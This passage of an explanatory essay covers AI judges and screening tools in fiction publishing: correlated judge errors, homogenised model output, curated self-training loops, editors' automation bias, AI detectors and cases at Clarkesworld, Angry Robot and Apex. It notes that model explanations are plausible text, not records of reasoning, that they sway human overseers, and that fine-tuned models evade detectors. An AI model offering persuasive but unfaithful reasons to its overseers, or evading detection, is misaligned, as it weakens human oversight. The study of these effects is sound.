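Studies of AI judges express the overlap in their errors as an effective number of independent judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation couldn't raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model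 family or the style of the instructions didn't eliminate shared errors. Twenty magazines that each write their own rubric may therefore still be using much the same judge.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that the market could instead share a single judge built from many varied ones, though they aren't sure this is practical. One difficulty is that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

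These tests have correct answers, which fiction doesn't. The closest evidence on fiction comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compared stories by ordinary models with stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before answering. Human readers preferred the reasoning model's story 55% of the time. A judge that combined five model configurations preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs, and each configuration strongly preferred it when judging alone. Editors with the human readers' preferences would have published both kinds of story, but any one of the five configurations would have given nearly all the places to the reasoning models' stories. One of the judges found those stories less predictable, so the preference for predictable prose seen in other experiments doesn't explain this result.

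### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The submissions may also be growing more alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Many of the models compared time to a river. The researchers also scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests usually score 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same request from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82.

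Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a baseline. Answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Compared with those answers, the effect is smaller but remains, with scores above 0.8 two to three times as common. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers, and people too have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. However, Kim and colleagues quote a study by Wenger and Kenett that found models' responses on creative tasks much more alike than people's.

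Another finding by Jiang and colleagues matters more for a gate, and the critique doesn't cover it. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and automated judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality, which would happen to some extent with any judge, and when the raters disagreed. Stories that divide readers benefit most from a choice of magazines. If half of all editors would love a story and half would hate it, its author will probably get it accepted within a few submissions, but magazines that share a judge would all give it the same verdict.

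Some evidence comes from a real selection process, peer review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) analysed 75,800 reviews and found that fully AI-generated ones had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The difference is small, and it concerns the content of the reviews, not which papers they favoured.

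### When accepted work trains the next model

A shared judge could also influence what future models write, because developers train models partly on published work. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed a simple version of this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). A generator produces K samples, a curator picks one, and the next generator learns from many such picks. The curator picks each sample with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the curator's score for it.

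They proved that if developers retrain only on the picks, the average score rises towards the highest score the first generator could reach, and the variation in scores disappears. When K is very large, each round multiplies the share of every kind of work by e^r, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Suppose a generator writes equal numbers of conventional and odd stories, and the judge scores conventional ones a point higher. Conventional stories would then make up 73% of the output after one round, 95% after three and 99% after five.

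Mixing in other work at each round limits the effect. If half the training data always comes from the original even mix, the conventional share in this example levels off at about 67%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that when a curator picks one sample in K, the generator stays within a fixed distance of the original data if curated output makes up less than 1/K of the training data. For a curator who picks one in 50, roughly the Bombay magazine's acceptance rate, that limit is 2%, although the loop may be stable at much higher shares.

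They also tested the loop on small photographs in ten categories. When the curator favoured aeroplanes, the generator eventually produced almost nothing else. A second curator favoured any image that a classifier could label confidently, whatever its category, but the mix of categories still became increasingly uneven. A judge that rewards polish could similarly push out a genre, even if genre isn't one of its criteria. Adding real photographs kept the categories roughly equal.

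Some of the model's assumptions fit publishing better than others. It is realistic to assume that published stories are more likely than rejected ones to become training data. A single fixed standard is unrealistic for a market of human editors but quite realistic for one with a shared judge. Training only on the latest picks is unrealistic because older books remain available and people keep writing, so the version with mixed data is closer to the truth. But human writing isn't a fixed reference, because writers read what gets published and learn what the judge accepts.

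Two later papers change other assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's tastes change along with the generator, and finds that tastes may drift and variety may collapse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines what happens when someone manipulates the choices, and finds that adding a limited amount of real data doesn't prevent the damage. None of this establishes that the loop is already operating in fiction. The mathematics also shows only that the judge's score will rise, and over-optimisation can make that score a poor guide to quality.

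### Human uniformity, and how to keep judges different

Human editors can make uniform judgments too. Forty-four publishers turned down *Shuggie Bain*, for example. Editors who took the same writing courses, rely on the same agents and follow the same fashions will tend to reject the same stories. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend their warning to any decision-makers with "identical or highly correlated evaluations". Automated judges therefore reduce a writer's chances of finding a magazine only if their verdicts are more alike than those of the editors they replace. If a few well-connected people already set the taste of a field, a varied set of models might improve those chances.

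Magazines could also tune a judge to each editor's taste by training it on her past decisions. This is possible in principle, because equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary training often fails to produce such variety unless developers aim for it. Twenty magazines could check whether this worked by having their editors and their tuned judges score the same 200 stories. If the judges' scores correlate with one another at 0.8 and the editors' at 0.5, tuning hasn't preserved the editors' differences in taste.

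Randomness can provide variety with less work. Kathleen Creel, whose objection to monoculture Hedden and Raghavan dispute, recommends that firms add some randomness to their decisions. Suppose each of 20 magazines has a person read a random tenth of the stories that the shared judge rejects. A rejected story sent to all 20 would then have an 88% chance of being read by at least one person. A magazine whose judge rejects 892 of 1,000 submissions would have about 89 more stories to read.

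## How people screen submissions when a model advises them

A common compromise is for a model to read the submissions first and for an editor to make the decisions. Those decisions reflect her taste only if she sees the stories the model misjudges, notices the mistakes, and overrules the model.

### Forty-eight health proposals

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for start-ups that address social problems. Its staff normally reject about half the applications before outside judges see the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how advice from GPT-4 would change this first screening. They randomly chose 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a 2024 challenge on fair access to health care and recruited 228 people to screen them. Seventy-two were experts drawn from MIT Solve's staff and reviewers,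 and 156 were students or recent graduates.

Each person worked in two of three conditions: without advice, with the model's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and with the recommendation and written reasons for it. Everyone could read the full proposals, but a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each one.

MIT Solve's staff regard three of their five criteria as objective: whether the project has a prototype, addresses the challenge question and uses technology. The other two are subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The last criterion is very close to what a magazine asks its first readers to judge.

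The researchers showed GPT-4 examples of past decisions and set its pass mark to suit MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half the proposals. It passed 20 of the 48 proposals. People passed 68% without advice, 62% with a recommendation and 57% with a recommendation and reasons. The table breaks down these pass rates by GPT-4's recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
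|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 41% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

People without advice passed 76% of the proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds and 78% of those it recommended, so its subjective rejections had almost no relation to what unaided readers thought. But when readers saw those rejections with reasons, they passed only 45% of the same proposals. The reasons made no clear difference to how readers responded to objective rejections. Experts followed the model's rejections about as readily as the students did.

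This doesn't prove GPT-4 was wrong. Screeners told the researchers that people often give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they have no clear reason to reject it, and MIT Solve has too few places to be that generous.

Outside judges' ratings of the proposals provide a better check, though the published versions of the study report different results. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, people who saw only recommendations chose better proposals than people in either of the other conditions. In a conference version covering 3,002 decisions, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), people chose better proposals with either kind of advice than with none. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes the newest version, in which only recommendations without reasons again improved people's choices. In all three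 versions, adding reasons made people more likely to follow the model but did not improve their decisions further.

The newest version also found that seeing the model's reasons led people to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovating with Generative AI* that the effect was strongest for borderline cases, where a human opinion is most valuable. They suggest withholding the reasons from screeners altogether. Screeners would lose less than it seems because, as Lane and colleagues point out, a model's explanation is plausible text and not a record of how it reached its verdict.

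The later versions reanalyse the same decisions, so they aren't evidence about newer models. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 rejected only about 16 of the 48 proposals on subjective grounds, so the most striking result rests on a small sample. Explanations also sometimes did more harm than good in a *Nature Medicine* study, reported by DHInsights (2026), in which doctors and laypeople assessed images of skin lesions.

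### When two judges do worse than one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. A first reader with this bias might reject a good story because the model marked it down, or miss a strong ending because the model's summary left it out.

A reader should usually follow a model that is usually right, so following its advice isn't always bias. An editor could measure the bias by giving her readers stories she has already judged, with deliberately wrong recommendations on some of them. If readers reject 10% of the good stories without advice and 25% when wrongly advised to reject them, bad advice leads them to reject 15 more good stories in every hundred. She would then weigh that loss against the improvement from good advice.

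In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* examines whether a person overseeing an AI adds anything or merely persuades others to trust it. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them was better alone. This is a demanding comparison, because advice that raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 75% counts as a failure if the model would have scored 80% by itself.

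Combinations of people and AI often fell short at making decisions and showed more promise at creating things, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Screening stories is a decision, even though the stories are creative. Combinations also tended to succeed where people outperformed the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most must have used systems quite unlike today's language models.

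A reader advised by a model can do worse than the model alone. Suppose that a reader is right about 70% of stories and a model about 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 38% of the stories, with the model right on 24% and the reader on 14%. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she will be right 75% of the time, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the model. To beat the model, she has to pick the right side in more than 63% of their disagreements. If the model were right 95% of the time, she would have to do so in more than 89%. Her review therefore helps only if she can tell which of the model's judgments are mistaken, and persuasive reasons seem to make that harder.

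If the standard for fiction is an editor's own opinion after a careful reading, she is almost by definition a better judge than the model, and people and models tend to work well together when the person is the better judge. But a tired first reader who gives a story two minutes doesn't have the same advantage.

### Peer review and grant proposals

Science is the closest large-scale parallel, because conferences and funders also receive more work than their experts can read. The comparison of AI-generated reviews with other reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference can't show whether AI help improves a human reviewer's verdict.

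Early screening of grant proposals resembles reading a slush pile more than peer review does. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) examines 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India, where programme officers do the first sorting instead of an expert committee. They work under severe time pressure with incomplete information, and often rely on informal rules of thumb.

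The parallel fails when the judgment is a matter of taste. A reviewer can check a model's claim that a study's sample is too small, but to judge its claim that a story's ending is unearned, she has to read the whole story, so the model has saved her no time. Some remedies don't transfer either. De Freitas and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite all submissions in a uniform style so that polish doesn't sway the evaluators. That might suit business proposals but not fiction.

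### Three ways to divide the reading

Advice saves little time if people still read everything. Decision times in the MIT Solve experiment were the same with and without advice, although the timer may explain that. MIT Solve says its tool halved screening time for more than 2,900 applications in 2025 while maintaining quality. It says manual screening takes over 190 hours, so the saving would be about two minutes per application. A 4,000-word story takes about 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a magazine could save more time per submission, but it would also risk more by skipping the reading.

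A publisher can let the model reject stories, let it set the order in which people read them, or have it check the stories that people reject. The table compares these options for 1,000 stories of 4,000 words each, ten of them good. As in the earlier example, the model passes 90% of the good stories and rejects 90% of the rest. People recognise 92% of the good stories they read in full, as estimated earlier for one reader making a generous first cut. The calculation assumes that people and the model make unrelated mistakes.

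| Workflow | Human reading time | Good stories that survive, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything, with no model | 278 hours | 9.2 |
| The model rejects, and people read what it passes | 30 hours | 8.3 |
| The model sets the order, and people read only the first 500 words of low-ranked stories unless they want to go on | at least 61 hours | 8.7 |
| People read everything, and the model picks some of their rejections for another reading | 299 hours | 9.9 |

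The third row assumes that the reader continues past 500 words in half of the good low-ranked stories. If people and the model tend to miss the same odd stories, the four results will be closer together.

Letting the model reject submissions saves editors by far the most time, but it doesn't protect good work. If the model passes a share s of the good work and people pass a share h of the good work they see, the share that survives is s × h. Better readers can raise h to 1, but the result can't exceed s because they never see the good work the model rejected.

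This design is easier to defend when the model removes only the clearly weak work. *Can AI Help in Ideation* analysed 4,191 ideas from 21 contests. Existing models couldn't match experts at choosing the best ideas, but a simple statistical model was efficient at removing those that experts considered bad. A publisher also needs to decide in advance how much good work it is willing to lose. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends setting such a limit for models that search the scientific literature, and having humans take over the review if a model fails to meet it. To be 95% confident of losing less than 5% of its good stories, a magazine would have to test the model on about 60 of them and see it reject none, which would take six rounds if each had ten good stories.

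When the model only orders the queue, every story still gets a human reading if the readers reach the end. The time saved comes only from giving low-ranked stories less attention. Many editors already abandon weak stories early, so the real saving would be smaller than the table suggests. If the editor stops reading once the issue is full, the remaining stories are in effect rejected unread because of their rank. Readers may also expect less of a story when they know it was ranked low. The magazine can reduce this bias by hiding the ranks and mixing some low-ranked stories into every batch. This would also show how many good stories the model had ranked low.

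Contest data suggest that ordering submissions can help, but mostly for reasons unrelated to language models. In *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, Yang, Borah and colleagues studied contests in which experts rate thousands of ideas and pass the promising ones on for further review. De Freitas and colleagues report that the data covered 153 contests and over 74,000 submissions. Ranking submissions by a combination of model and expert ratings could find every finalist the sponsors chose while sending 28.4% fewer submissions to review than ranking by average expert score. Most of that gain came from giving the experts' ratings different weights. Because the method needed those ratings, it would save a magazine work in later rounds but not in the first.

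Having the model read after people do helps catch good stories that they rejected by mistake. This order also prevents automation bias in the first reading, because readers decide before they see any advice. Several of the MIT Solve screeners asked for it. In the example, the model would pick about 76 of the 750 stories that people had rejected. A second reader would spend 21 hours on those and recover an average of two-thirds of a good story.

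That is a poor return for a magazine already short of first readers, but if the model recommends a dull story at this stage, someone wastes only a quarter of an hour. Persuasive reasons are also less dangerous here, because they can only get a story read again. De Freitas and colleagues propose having a model write the strongest possible case for an idea before people score it, and a magazine could try this with the stories its first readers turned down.

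## What publishers and magazines have experienced since 2023

Clarkesworld, a science fiction and fantasy magazine that prints newcomers alongside famous authors, stopped accepting submissions on 20 February 2023 because people were sending it machine-written stories faster than its team could reject them. *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024) quotes the tweet announcing the closure, in which the editor, Neil Clarke, added, "It shouldn't be hard to guess why." ChatGPT had been available for less than three months.

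The magazine used to catch about ten plagiarised or reworked stories a month, according to Newser's *Sci-Fi Publisher Overwhelmed With AI Submissions*. In January 2023 it banned the senders of about 120 submissions, and in the first 20 days of February it banned more than 500. Clarke told NPR that machines had written about 400 of the 1,100 stories received that month, according to Moher's *Angry Robot and Angry Writers*. Good e-Reader puts the figures at 500 machine-written stories and 700 by people. Machines wrote 36% of the stories by the first count and 42% by the second. Both counts rely on Clarke recognising machine prose, so any machine-written story that fooled him was counted as human.

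The chatbot-written stories he recognised were easy to reject. He told CNN, in remarks reprinted in Slashdot's *Workers Complain AI is Actually Increasing the 'Intensity' of Their Work*, that they were some of the worst stories the magazine had seen. But he also said that "the quantity is burying us" and that the submissions had almost doubled his team's workload. Willison (2023) quotes him explaining that some magazines suffered more than others because websites about writing for money send people to well-known markets that are always open. Clarkesworld paid 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story would earn $600, and a chatbot can write one in a minute or two.

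Magazines with short submission windows had the same problem. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* reports 2,800 stories in a single two-week window and cites AI as a big reason. It calls all the AI stories "complete trash", but that judgment can only apply to the ones its staff identified. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) reports that The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction closed its online submissions a few months after Clarkesworld, that other magazines closed without a reopening date, and that some editors began to rely on contacts they already trusted. Relying on contacts keeps out strangers' good stories as well as their machine-written ones.

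### Clarkesworld's filter

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023. In 2025 it received 14,805 submissions, about 130 a month more than the year before (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). That total excludes stories that led to bans but includes those Clarke found suspicious without being certain. The suspicious stories also rose by about 130 a month, so the number of other submissions stayed about the same.

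In a May 2025 post, Clarke explained how the magazine copes. An automated check that he maintains sends suspicious stories to a separate queue, which he reads alone and the first readers can't open. If he is certain a story is generated or plagiarised, he bans the sender. If he is only 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for scrutiny next time. If he thinks the software made a mistake, he moves the story back to the main queue and looks for the cause. He has published some of the stories he moved back.

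Clarke says the check's second queue has added substantial work to his week, which he accepts so that the magazine can stay open to unknown writers. He calls the check a "pressure valve" and credits it with getting the magazine through surges worse than the one that closed it. The check resembles the workflow in which a model sets the reading order and people make every decision, except that it sorts stories by their probable origin rather than their quality.

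Clarke argues that a false alarm only delays a writer, by between a few hours and a couple of weeks, because the magazine has no monthly limit on acceptances. This is true of the false alarms he recognises. But in January 2026 he wrote that when he is unsure about a suspicious story, he is happy to reject it and move on, because researching each one would take too long. An honest writer rejected this way loses the chance of a sale and faces extra suspicion next time. Clarke is confident that none of those stories would have reached the second round. He may be right, but he read them knowing that the software had flagged them, and in the experiments with Queneau's *Exercises in Style* a label alone changed people's verdicts.

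The 2025 figures also allow an unplanned comparison between editors and first readers. Only 179 stories reached the second round, 20 fewer than in 2024, even though submissions had risen. Clarke attributes this to editors doing more of the first reading that year, since they pass fewer stories than the magazine's first readers do. Yet acceptances were already three higher than in 2024, with some decisions still to come. If he is right, the editors would later have rejected most of the extra stories that first readers would have passed. But the two years had different stories, so the comparison can't show whether the editors missed any good ones.

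Machine-written submissions have become harder to define. The first waves were wholly generated and came from outside the United States, but Clarke says that the US now produces the most and that more submissions are only partly generated. In an interview for *AI 시대 문학을 보는 두 시선*, a 2026 feature in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, he said that people now rework more of the machine's text by hand. He added that he had never expected the magazine's ban on AI to stop such submissions and that its purpose was to make the magazine's position clear.

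### Angry Robot's five hours

Angry Robot, a British publisher of science fiction and fantasy, announced a period in which writers could submit novels without an agent. It disclosed in the small print that a software tool called Storywise would help sort the submissions. Writers objected at once, and the publisher dropped the tool five hours later.

Its publisher, Eleanor Teasdale, told Moher that Storywise would have sent each manuscript to the right editor and flagged any that broke the rules on length or genre or looked machine-written, but would not have judged whether a book was good. She said people would still have read every submission and checked the flagged ones to confirm the problem. She wanted the tool because the company had fallen so far behind in earlier open periods that it told writers to treat a long silence as a rejection.

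Most of that job needs little or no taste, but sending a manuscript to the right editor needs more. If editors at the company have different tastes, the choice of editor partly determines whether the book succeeds, and a novel sent to the wrong one can lose its best chance without anyone judging it badly.

Teasdale also distinguished Storywise from generative AI. But according to Moher, the tool's website mentions content generated from submissions, including synopses and loglines (one-sentence summaries). Angry Robot may not have planned to use them, but an editor who reads a generated synopsis first will start the novel with an opinion that software helped form, even if it never gives a score.

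When Moher asked whether Angry Robot's own staff would be comfortable accepting AI evaluations of their work, Teasdale answered, "We wouldn't." The writers were reacting similarly. The publisher withdrew before using Storywise to read anything, so the episode is evidence about what writers would tolerate but doesn't show how well the tool sorts.

Seattle Worldcon, the 2025 World Science Fiction Convention, met similar anger for using ChatGPT on a task that involved no creative work. According to File 770's *Seattle Worldcon 2025 Tells How ChatGPT Was Used in Panelist Selection Process*, volunteers used it to look for scandals in panellists' pasts after the programme team had chosen them. The volunteers entered only names, and staff checked the links ChatGPT returned before disqualifying fewer than five people. The organisers apologised and promised to have an outside team repeat the vetting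 without AI.

### What publishers use now

Book publishers have adopted AI with less publicity. Friedman (2026) writes in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that every major publisher now uses AI in its normal business, though not necessarily in editing or design. Penguin Random House has publicly acknowledged using software to detect AI writing. Friedman guesses that many others do too but don't disclose it, and points out that a large company doesn't always know what its thousands of employees are doing. She expects that agents and editors who use no AI will become hard to find.

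Penguin Random House's detector checks where a text came from, and the routine uses Friedman describes are meant to free time for working with authors. None of this amounts to letting a model choose manuscripts. But Friedman's account also means that writers can't assume only people have assessed their book just because the publisher hasn't mentioned AI. An editor could ask a chatbot for an opinion on a manuscript, and the writer would have no way of finding out.

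One magazine has used AI to reduce its need for submissions. Take a Break Fiction Feast, a British monthly of short stories for women, told its regular writers in June 2026 that it was pausing commissions because it had received too many stories. On 1 July it told them it was also using AI tools for stories it produced in-house, according to *Take a Break fiction magazine pauses commissions and starts using AI* (Brooker, 2026). The July issue carried nine stories credited to "The Fiction Feast Team" and 20 by named authors. Brooker's publication, Press Gazette, ran several of the team's stories through the AI detector Pangram, which rated them 100% AI-generated.

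Someone at Fiction Feast still decides which machine-written stories to print. But in-house stories don't compete with outside work the way submissions compete with each other. If the staff have nine pages of the contents list to fill and can do it with a generator, an outside writer has to beat a story that costs almost nothing, regardless of which one the editors think is better fiction.

### Stories that got past the editors

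In July 2026, several science fiction and fantasy publishers came to believe that stories their editors had accepted were machine-written. *Our Heads Are Better Than AI*, a letter to writers from the president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), lists announcements by Cast of Wonders and Apex that they were rescinding publication, and a press statement on AI by Reckoning Press. SFWA's magazine, Planetside, also took down a work.

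Lesley Conner, Apex's editor-in-chief, confirms in Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that the magazine had published an AI story in its previous issue. Neither she nor SFWA gives the evidence that AI wrote the stories, or the authors' side. These publishers did lose confidence in work they had chosen, but it is less certain in each case that they were right to.

According to SFWA, the scam spreads when someone places a machine-written story with one publication, then mentions that credit when submitting to others. Planetside's editors had trusted work that came with credits from major publications. But an earlier sale shows only that another editor liked a different story, and that editor may have been fooled. When editors treat credits as proof that a writer is genuine, one magazine's mistake makes the next magazine's mistake more likely, so different editors can make the same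 errors even though each judges submissions separately.

Editors will almost certainly accept an occasional AI story if people keep submitting them. If a machine-written story has a 1% chance of acceptance, a person who sends out 100 of them has a 63% chance of selling at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A human writer who takes a month over each story would need more than eight years to write 100. Conner therefore expects AI stories to slip through again, and writes of "when—not if".

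Planetside is now changing how it verifies authors and trains its editors. New writers in countries where the magazine has few contacts are the hardest to verify. SFWA warns against blacklisting by region. Clarkesworld's figures suggest that a regional ban wouldn't work well anyway, because most of its suspicious stories come from the country with the most writers it wants to keep.

### Three novels

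The same doubts have affected much larger deals. Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* lost its publisher over suspected AI use, and Kreizman's *It's Getting Harder to Spot AI in Contemporary Publishing* calls this the first cancellation of a major book deal for that reason. H. M. Wolfe's self-published *Daggermouth* won a seven-figure deal for distribution by Simon & Schuster. An article in The Atlantic raised allegations about the book, and Pangram gave it a score of 60%, but the deal went ahead, according to *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*, by Schmidt, Michel and Brammer. The two decisions reflect how much risk each company would accept and don't establish how either author wrote the book.

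The third author, Jerry Falade, denies using AI. His debut crime novel reportedly sold for $2 million after a 14-way auction, but his agents then withdrew it. They told publishers that they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". They had asked him about AI while they were submitting the book, and believed him when he said he hadn't used any.

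In their email, the agents judge the novel by whether they can show that a machine didn't write it. They don't claim that one did. An honest writer who kept no early drafts would fail that test too. Falade has hired a lawyer and posted excerpts of messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the messages are genuine, they are good evidence that the project was his, but they can't show how he wrote later versions. Dated drafts with their revisions would be more informative. Friedman says that writers often ask her how to prove they wrote their own work, and that she has no straightforward answer.

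Two of the three people who discuss the case with the publicist Kathleen Schmidt and colleagues infer that something must have been wrong, because agents don't lightly give up a commission that Schmidt puts at $300,000. But the agents also have to sell other books to the same publishers, and losing their trust could cost more than one commission. The agents might therefore have withdrawn the book because they had strong evidence or because they were very afraid of a scandal. Schmidt thought many of their public statements looked like an attempt to save face. None of the three had read the manuscript.

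Falade says that three Black authors won major deals in 2026 and that all three deals were later cancelled or disrupted over suspicions about AI. He objects to an assumption that when a Black writer's book attracts attention, "the work could not possibly be their own", and adds that white writers who openly use AI have kept their careers. Three cases are too few to measure a bias, which would require knowing how many authors of each race won comparable deals and how many of them had their manuscripts scrutinized. Scrutiny matters because people test the manuscripts they already suspect. If publishers check one group's books four times as often, honest writers in that group will face about four times as many false accusations, even if the detector treats every text alike.

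It is also unclear what the affair shows about editors' taste. If a machine wrote much of the novel, many experienced editors admired machine prose enough to bid for it. If Falade wrote it, their judgement was sound and the mistake came afterwards. The agents still called the manuscript "incredible" as they withdrew it, so they were not disputing its quality. John Paul Brammer, an author in the same discussion, is harsher and says that people who reward AI-affected prose lack skill as readers. He finds its habits obvious, such as benches that watch and rocks that remember, though he admits that he has surely been fooled too. Readers who rely on such habits to identify machine prose cannot know how much of it they miss.

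### What a detector adds

In Falade's case, as Schmidt understands it, an editor first suspected AI, and the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch then ran the manuscript through Pangram. The editor's suspicion and the test result may be closer to one piece of evidence than two independent ones. In the experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, trained readers tended to dislike the same excerpts that Pangram rated as most machine-like, and clichés explained part of the connection. A human writer who often uses those clichés could make an editor suspicious and set off the detector for the same reason.

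How often a detector's flags are right also depends on how much of the work it checks is machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written work and wrongly flags 1% of human work. In Clarkesworld's February 2023 submissions, which included 400 machine-written stories and 700 human ones, it would flag 380 of the former and 7 of the latter, so 98% of its flags would be right. If a publisher ran it on 1,000 manuscripts it had already bought, of which 10 were machine-written, it would flag nine or ten of those and about ten human-written ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

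The consequences of a false flag differ too. Seven honest writers at Clarkesworld would wait longer for an answer, provided that Clarke recognised their work as human, while ten honest novelists could lose their book deals. Kreizman describes detectors as "notoriously flawed at best, ruinous to new authors at worst", and whether they ruin new authors depends less on the software than on what a publisher does with the result.

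Percentages such as the 60% for *Daggermouth* are easy to misread. The score could mean that the detector attributes 60% of the text to a machine, or that it estimates a 60% chance that a machine was involved. The first would be a confident claim about part of the book, while the second would leave it uncertain whether a machine was involved at all. Under either reading, the score would not show whether the author had a chatbot draft the chapters or used software to smooth her own sentences, which publishers' rules treat differently. The growing number of partly generated stories at Clarkesworld makes this ambiguity more common.

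Detectors also miss AI-generated text when someone puts effort into the prose. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model further on particular authors' books, the detector Pangram flagged only 3% of its excerpts. A publisher that relies on a clean result will therefore catch careless AI users but wrongly trust work from careful ones.

Fiction Feast is a rare case where a detector's results can be checked against a magazine's own admission. Pangram rated the team's stories as entirely machine-written, and the magazine had told its writers that it used AI tools for exactly those stories, although it hadn't said how much of the writing the tools did. It would be useful to run Pangram on the 20 stories by named authors too. If those authors wrote their own work, any flags would be false alarms, and the test would help readers judge how far to trust the other results.

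### Who should decide, and who has time

SFWA's letter argues that "AI cannot save us from AI," and SFWA's president wants humans to make the decisions. The letter also acknowledges that some magazines use detectors to reduce the load on volunteers, with a person making the final decision. The slogan is therefore about who makes that decision. It can't be a claim that people are more accurate, because the letter is about stories that people had just accepted by mistake.

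In December 2025, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the Nebula Awards, announced that works written entirely with a language model would be ineligible. After objections, it extended the exclusion to works that used one for any part, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun.

Romie Stott, an editor at Strange Horizons, is concerned first about the writers she might wrongly turn away. The magazine has always taken people's word about who they are, and she intends to keep believing that they wrote what they send, even when a text has the kinds of lists or dashes common in chatbot writing. "If that means some cheaters get past me, I'll live with it," she writes. If someone alleged that a published poem was machine-written, she would handle it much as she has handled plagiarism. She might take the poem down, leave it up with a note, or disagree with the allegation.

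That policy is sensible partly because little money is at stake. Stott mentions fifty-dollar payments that aren't worth pursuing across the world, and no poem will attract a $2 million bid. The policy also limits the harm from a mistake, since a magazine that promises only good faith can admit an error and carry on.

At Apex, one story took up the whole team's attention. Conner writes that she felt she had to treat every author as a suspect, and that for the first time in 15 years as an editor she wondered whether the job was worth it. She was also caring for her dying grandmother, and most people in her position work for very little money. Stott and Conner both oppose machine-written submissions, and both accept that some will get through. Accepting one by mistake does much more harm to Apex, because it has promised its readers that this won't happen.

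Kreizman sees a labour problem. Corporate publishers have cut so many staff that the remaining editors do two or three people's work, and Kreizman wants them to have time to edit. An editor who works closely on every sentence is more likely to notice when something is off, and will fix clunky prose whoever wrote it. This would help a large publisher that has already bought a book, but it would be less help to a magazine choosing among 1,200 stories a month, because close editing comes after selection. Kathleen Schmidt's description of the present system supports Kreizman's diagnosis. She says that publishing has no uniform policy on checking manuscripts for AI and relies on the experience and "gut checks" of agents and editors.

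Kevin Breen, who founded a small press, suggests in *Action Items for Apprehenders of Meaning* that a publisher who states its position on AI plainly may persuade an author to submit or a bookseller to stock a book. Angry Robot stated its plans plainly and dropped the tool within an afternoon because of the row that followed. A publisher that had used the same software quietly would have avoided the row, which gives other publishers less reason to follow Breen's advice.

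The people who defend these tools make modest claims for them. Clarke wants a filter because without one he would have to close submissions to writers he doesn't know. Teasdale wanted faster replies, and her alternative was a policy of not replying. Both rightly compared software with what an overworked staff actually does, and neither claimed that it can identify good stories. When people urge Clarke to judge AI stories "on their own merits", he answers that they are nowhere near his standard and that he wouldn't want them anyway, just as he doesn't want mysteries or romances.

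The arguments on the two sides mostly don't conflict. Someone can agree with SFWA that people should decide, and with Clarke that software should divide the queue first. The two sides would disagree if a publisher proposed to reject stories unread because a model rated their quality as poor, and Angry Robot's experience suggests that writers would object.

### What nobody has counted

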